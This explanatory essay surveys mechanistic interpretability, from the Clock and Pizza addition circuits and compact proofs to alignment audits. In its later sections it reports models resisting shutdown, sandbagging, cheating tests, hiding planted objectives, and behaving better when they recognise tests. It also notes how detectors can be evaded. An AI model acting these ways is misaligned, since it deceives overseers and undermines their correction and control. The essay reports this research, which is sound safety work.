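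The team concluded that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the two inputs, A and B, using the standard identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The same method works on a clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 7 is at 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give

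cos(A + B) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(A + B) = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate C the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

which is highest when C is the correct sum. In the clock example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

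With 113 positions on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions apart. If the five scores count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and each neighbour totals about −2.

Much of the evidence for this algorithm comes from the weights. The table that converts input numbers into activations could have used 56 different circles, but it has large values for only six, and the rest of the network uses five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. The output weights use ten signals from the neurons, two for each circle, and the predicted values of cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) account for 93–98% of the variation in these signals.

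Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by ablation. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles to compute its answers. But if deleting the unexplained parts improves the network, the explanation describes a slightly better network than the one the researchers trained. The predicted formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. The other 5% hardly matters for getting sums right, but a complete explanation of this network would have to include it.

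The team also used the explanation to study training. These networks first memorise the training pairs, then suddenly succeed on new ones after about 10,000 passes through the data, a phenomenon known as grokking. The team measured how much the network relied on the five circles and found that the addition mechanism had formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

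### What did the full explanation leave out?

The 2023 paper says it "fully" reverse-engineers the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition this way. But *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) said that fully comprehending how transformers do the task remained challenging, especially in theory. Other researchers have since found networks that add in a different way and shown that the original explanation treated one layer as a black box.

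In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a limit of 59. Some used the algorithm described above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others averaged the two points instead of adding their angles, a method the paper calls the Pizza. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies at 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, the same direction as 90 degrees, so the answer is again 3.

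The Pizza fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums are 2 and 10. When the inputs are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention they had fixed in advance. When they left it only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and its errors depended on the distance between the inputs. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock. With three circles, the network got 91% right, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

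The Clock and Pizza algorithms do not cover every network either. Only 34% of the team's one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which the team left for future study. One person's genome is a good guide to most of another's, but an explanation of one addition network may not apply to another, even if both get every sum right.

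The difference may depend partly on how closely researchers look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of recovering a number from several pieces of partial information. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer is in every group's set. At this level the two algorithms are the same, though the neurons carry them out differently.

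The layer of neurons had remained a black box. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero can produce products of sines and cosines. For the Pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how it does so.

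Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation for Pizza networks. Let s be the angle of the midpoint and C the angle of a candidate answer. Each neuron has its own offset φ. It computes the cosine of s + φ, replaces a negative result with zero, and contributes to the candidate's score in proportion to cos(C + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread offsets, their total would be the integral

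∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is highest when C is twice the midpoint's angle, which is the correct answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way that students estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

In the network that the team studied most closely, the offsets are spread roughly evenly, and the approximation is off by only 3–5%. Of 151 networks that the team trained in the same way, only 100 showed the full pattern, in which every neuron has matching input and output circles.

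Yip and colleagues also explained why these networks' final scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Most neurons carry a weaker signal from a second circle, on which the numbers are twice as far apart. This signal helps most when the two inputs are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong's team had noticed the extra circles but thought they played no significant part in the final predictions.

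Yip's team did not study the original Clock network, so their result does not show how its neurons multiply sines and cosines. Unlike the Human Genome Project, interpretability had no rule in 2023 about which gaps were acceptable, so researchers could call an explanation full while one layer remained a black box.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network has no simple explanation when they have only described it badly. In studies of modular multiplication, networks seemed to use every possible circle, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, if only remainders after division by 7 count, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which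 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6. If researchers arrange the numbers by these exponents instead of by size, only a few circles remain.

### Can a proof show how much researchers understand?

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Researchers use their explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. The explanation scores higher when that figure is closer to the true accuracy and when the proof is shorter.

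The team tried this on networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no layer of neurons. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this to work.

A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whichever number it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. For the inputs 20, 18, 17 and 5, the head gives about 90% of its attention to 20, so it outputs 20.

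Because attention computes a weighted average, the team could prove that the network handles some inputs correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the number of cases to check from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so the team shortened the proof further by grouping many small numbers together and assuming the worst case for the whole group.

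| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (checks every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's basic structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The attention pattern, without knowing which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description of attention more closely.

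This method avoids some of the weaknesses of fidelity scores. The proof covers every input, and researchers do not have to choose a replacement for the parts they have not explained, because they assume those parts reduce accuracy as much as possible. But the guarantee is an average, so a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% does not establish what happens on the other 4.7% of inputs. Researchers also need an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

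The main obstacle was what the team calls compounding structureless errors. A simplified description of a network is slightly wrong in many places, and these errors usually partly cancel. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless researchers can show that the errors do not all have the same sign. When the team simplified each of the four tables of weights that control attention, the actual error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee was useless.

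Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Pizza. When they checked every input, their formula was wrong by 3–5%, but without doing so they could prove only that the error was at most 48–70%. Gross's team suspects that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, even researchers who have found the whole mechanism might be unable to prove much about it. Gross's team suggests accepting arguments about what typically happens instead of requiring proof.

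### Predicting a network without running it

ARC, which funded the compact proofs project, has taken up this idea. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, explaining a network means reasoning from its weights to estimate how well it performs. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. It has to compete with sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting the errors), but it does not have to be a proof.

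Sampling is hard to beat. If a network's true accuracy is p, an estimate from n random inputs is typically wrong by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Measuring an accuracy of 95.3% on 10,000 randomly sampled inputs gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes ARC's test if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is less useful for rare failures, since a network that fails once in a billion inputs will probably show no failures in a million samples. An estimate from the weights might still detect the risk.

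ARC has spent most effort on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. It has two neurons, and each replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 3. After the first input, the neurons hold 5 and 0. After the second, the first neuron computes −5 + 0 + 3 = −2 and passes on 0, while the second computes 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 and passes on 2. The score for position one is the first neuron's result minus the second's, which is −2, and the score for position two is the reverse, which is 2. The network therefore chooses position two, which holds the 3.

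The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights do not balance exactly, so it can be wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of one in 13,000 from the size of the imbalance, which is about one part in 2,048. The calculated rate is very close to the measured one. Estimating it as accurately by sampling would have required tens of thousands of inputs.

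| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99% |

ARC's second test of whether an explanation is complete is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. Correctly guessing one coin toss is one bit of surprise. Without an explanation, a network's high accuracy is very surprising. An explanation removes this surprise but relies on facts about the weights that are somewhat surprising themselves. For the smallest network, these were the signs and sizes of certain weights (14 bits), four comparisons between quantities (4 bits) and two near-equalities (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that training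 used to select its weights.

This standard comes closer to a natural endpoint than the others considered so far, because researchers do not have to choose an acceptable error rate or size. But the optimisation is hard to measure, and ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches it for the smallest network.

The test also rules out explanations that merely list cases. ARC explained the smallest network by dividing its possible inputs into six regions and checking each one. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, so the surprises in such a list would soon exceed the information in the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the list. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling, but ARC is less sure that its understanding of this network is complete.

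ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons in the network with 432 weights do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and ARC could not match them to the neurons of its handmade version. It also could not account for the errors in its approximations, so it has no good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has challenged others to do it.

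Several readers took up the challenge. One closely predicted the activations of four neurons from the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that the network stores positions along a spiral in its activations and makes a small correction depending on whether the largest or second-largest number came first. These findings are advances, but they rely partly on patterns the readers observed by running the network. None of the accounts posted in the discussion includes an estimate from the weights that matches sampling.

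R1, the language model Goodfire has studied, has about 21 billion times as many weights as the largest network ARC thinks it more or less understands. ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model almost has to be able to understand these small networks first. This may be too strong, because a larger network can be easier to explain. ARC's handmade solution to the ten-number task uses 22 neurons instead of 16, and is simpler and more accurate. A language model might likewise have room for a simpler method, but researchers would still have to find it among billions of unrelated weights.

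### Could finding a circuit take too long?

Even if a network has a simple explanation, researchers may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. A layer with 512 neurons, like the one in the modular-addition network, has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets of neurons, so nobody can test them all as candidate circuits. Computer scientists ask whether some method could always avoid such a search.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, is the main work on how hard it is to find circuits in neural networks, and is cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It shows that many circuit-finding questions are intractable in general, including the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. Under assumptions most computer scientists accept, the time any method needs to answer these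 questions for every network grows out of control as networks get larger. Some remain intractable even if researchers accept an approximate answer. Questions that ask for less, such as finding a circuit that is not necessarily the smallest, can be feasible.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studied questions about single decisions, such as which parts of an input are enough to guarantee the output, and found that some are hard even for networks with few layers. Circuit finding is a different but related problem, and this result makes it less likely that circuits are hard to find only in deep networks. If depth were the only obstacle, researchers could still explain shallow networks.

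These results concern the hardest possible networks, and trained ones may be much easier to explain. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is also intractable in general, yet programs have found the best route through thousands of real cities. Training may favour networks with a simple structure. The modular-addition network could have used 56 circles but used only five, and researchers found them without searching through subsets of neurons. However, the tasks in these studies have simple mathematical solutions, and nobody knows whether training produces similarly simple structure when a network learns to write essays.

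ARC's network has 432 weights and 16 neurons. A computer could test all 65,536 subsets of those neurons, but researchers still can't explain how they produce the right answer 95.3% of the time. This suggests that something besides the length of the search makes networks hard to explain.

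## Could interpretability declare a limited completion, as the genome project did?

Interpretability researchers could at present declare a limited completion only for narrow claims, such as having explained one behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The genome project could leave out regions without casting doubt on the letters it had read. Leaving part of a model unexplained, however, casts doubt on any claim that the model is safe, because that part may contain the behaviour that matters. Some researchers therefore still aim to explain whole models. Others measure how well partial methods find particular problems. In their tests so far, auditors have missed many problems and sometimes raised false alarms about harmless models.

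### Why could geneticists leave part of the genome out?

The unread DNA sometimes led people who used the reference to report false variants. But the project's claim was about the letters it had listed, and a correct letter on chromosome 7 stayed correct whatever an unread centromere contained. The gaps also stayed in the same places, so later geneticists knew where to look for the missing DNA.

Researchers can make a similar claim about a circuit, for example that it closes quotation marks in a certain kind of Python code. That claim can be true whatever the model does with other text. But the claim that a model will not insert security flaws into the code it writes is about the model's output, which any part of the model can affect.

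The loss of fidelity when a model is replaced by its explained parts does not reliably show how much remains unexplained. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq imagines destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2's predictions might change a great deal, while GPT-4 might still get many common cases roughly right with the remaining 5%. The same small loss could therefore mean that far more structure is missing from the explanation of the larger model.

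Developers could avoid the problem by removing the unexplained part instead of labelling it. This worked for the small network that does modular addition, but it would make a language model perform much worse. When OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model became much worse at predicting text, and the rest of it was still unexplained.

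### The case for explaining everything

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model that is scheming, or hiding its real goals, might behave just like one that is not.

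Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on future systems, which he expects to look very different from today's. He concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential reward is worth the bet.

The commenter who argued that certainty about one answer requires explaining the whole model also thought that no person could hold that much detail in their head. The commenter did not see why Gao should call his goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for good approximate arguments, but still wanted most of this research to continue.

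This objection is much stronger against some claims than others. Researchers can show that a model represents the fact that someone is testing it by finding that representation, even if much of the model is still unexplained. Such partial knowledge gives much weaker support to the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because researchers have to rule one out everywhere in the model.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised the possibility of dividing the relevant inputs into small regions and finding an explanation for each, even if no single explanation held for all of them. This might allow a limited endpoint. Geneticists similarly divided their work by chromosome, but they knew that the chromosomes made up the whole genome. Interpretability researchers would have to show that no important input fell outside their regions.

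### The case for settling for less

Nanda (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for a "proxy task", a related task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that has a measurable result. If the problem is catching deceptive models, the proxy task might be to discover a goal that colleagues have secretly planted in a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, including methods that do not look inside the model.

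One of its investigations looked at why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while working through maths problems. This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and attributed the behaviour to confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They answered their question without explaining any of the model's weights, but the answer applied to one model in one setting. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

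Nanda's team thinks networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail or bound its effects, and accepts that its understanding will be incomplete. This approach is the closest counterpart in interpretability to leaving out heterochromatin. But only a bound would let researchers say that the tail could not cause a serious failure, and they do not yet know how to calculate one for a large model.

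One reader objected that this kind of planning discourages major discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights. Its members disagree about how much of it to do, but they think the field already does too much of it because many researchers enjoy it.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described reverse engineering a model to "say for sure there's no deception" as a narrow view of how the field could help. He suggested investigating specific warning signs instead. For example, if a model writes a serious vulnerability into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was confused or something worse was going on.

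### Can an explanation be both detailed and graspable?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks doubts that anyone can reach Gao's goal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he argues that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, about a billion times the size of a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, Hendrycks says, engineers could probably have built something far simpler.

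An explanation can be useful even if it is too large for one person to hold in mind. Nobody can remember 3 billion letters of DNA, but a clinician can look up the few that matter to a patient. An explanation of a model could likewise be a very large reference work, if researchers could find the relevant entries and trust that the rest would not change the answer.

Hendrycks's argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Compression preserves general patterns and loses rare cases. He thinks much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in these cases. He also cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons that seemed to perform one task, but those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

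He recommends instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. This may be more practical, but researchers would be giving up on a complete account from the start, and they would still need another way to find the exceptions.

### What would "most model problems" mean?

Amodei has set a goal short of a full explanation. He wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagines something like a brain scan that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and many other faults. The 2027 target is earlier than his forecast in the same essay, where he bet on a reliable diagnostic method for very advanced AI within five to ten years.

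Amodei's goal does not require researchers to explain every part of a model, unlike Ho's prediction that they will "figure it all out" in 2028. But to say they had found most of a model's problems, they would need to know how many it has. Finding most could also leave considerable risk. If a model has ten serious problems and a scan has a 90% chance of detecting each, independently of the others, the chance of detecting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

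Although nobody can count the undiscovered problems in a real model, researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many auditors find.

### How often do auditors find a planted problem?

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded, even though the first group had trained the model to conceal its objective. Amodei says that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

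Nanda's team admires the experiment but notes that the auditors received a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real model with an unknown problem.

People cannot repeat such a game fairly once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. It found the planted objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

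AuditBench extends the test to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

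| What the agent could use | Behaviours found |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers whose opening words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI to write a wide range of inputs, without examining the model's internals. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write the inputs itself. Shifting the activations towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

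Tools that used the model's internals helped more when the models were easy to audit. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat on average. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. On these, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

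Examining a model's internals sometimes gave the agent useful clues. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts when using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight by revealing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Asking the model to continue varied passages, however, raised it to 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to identify the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

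These success rates may not apply to problems that arise by accident. Planted behaviours come from a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. All the main results also come from versions of one base model. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the benchmark could not test whether the agent would recognise a model without one.

### Can auditors recognise a harmless model?

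*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous system with too few safeguards. In this experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, one team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and was allowed to make the harmless ones look suspicious.

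A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and running probes, which are simple detectors for properties such as deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still got only two of the five right, slightly fewer than it would have got on average by tossing a coin for each model.

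Here, examining the models' internals worked better than studying their outputs. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. The overall result in AuditBench was the opposite, so the better approach seems to depend on the problem and on how the model acquired it. The experiment had only one auditing team and few models, so it cannot provide reliable error rates.

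The second team had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But developers who only want an accurate test score do not need to know which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, but warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the artificial kind.

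Anthropic has designed a similar blind test for a lightweight version of its pre-release audit, with three models that commit sabotage and two ordinary models. The sabotaging models delete data or make harmful changes to code, mostly when Anthropic staff use them, and nobody trained them to avoid detection. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the audit works in basic cases.

### What if a model recognises the test?

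A developer can also make a limited claim without looking inside a model. Suppose that the developer tests it on n randomly chosen conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so 30,000 conversations without a failure would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than once in 10,000 conversations. That is the same figure as the genome project's error limit. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

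While auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, Anthropic found a case where this assumption failed. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. Nanda's team explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and took the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic responded by comparing the model's activations on prompts that suggested a test with those on prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracting the difference from its activations during the audit. For example, if two activations averaged 3 and 1 on the test prompts and 1 and 1 on the real-user prompts, they would subtract 2 from the first and leave the second alone. With this change, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

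This is good evidence that partial methods can be useful before a release. The researchers did not have to explain the rest of the model to discover that a reassuring result was unreliable. The audit also counts against Hendrycks's earlier claim that interpretability had produced almost no returns, although the method was closer to the high-level approach he recommends than to reverse engineering. According to Nanda's team, sparse autoencoders did no better at this task.

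Anthropic's tests used contrived situations, so the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The change also only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so some misbehaviour may have remained hidden. But the subtracted difference might have included something related to misbehaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused some of the misbehaviour they observed. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

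### Do several partial methods add up?

If no method is reliable alone, developers can combine several. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues for this approach as a way to improve the odds of catching a misaligned model, rather than to reach near-certainty. Interpretability can contribute even if it is less accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes.

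Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem, and that an audit would find the problem 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

A second method with the same success rate, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce this chance to about 1.7%. If the second method missed exactly the same problems as the first, the chance would stay at 4.3%.

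AuditBench offers some evidence that different methods find different things. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because it relied on the transcripts instead of asking its own questions. Developers might therefore find more by running the methods separately and pooling the results.

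Combining methods probably helps least with models whose problems are well hidden. On the hardest models in AuditBench, no additional tool made much difference, which suggests that the tools missed many of the same problems. Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If five methods each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent, 41% of harmless models will be flagged at least once.

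Models can also change in ways that make the methods fail. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that if developers use a detector's signal to improve a model, they push the model toward hiding what the detector is meant to find. This should happen more slowly if they use the signal only to choose between training methods than if they train directly against it. The commenter expected a fuller understanding to be harder to evade, since researchers could correct a problem at its source. Auditors have to measure their detection rates again whenever developers train a new model, whereas the gaps in the genome stayed in place as geneticists developed better ways to find them.
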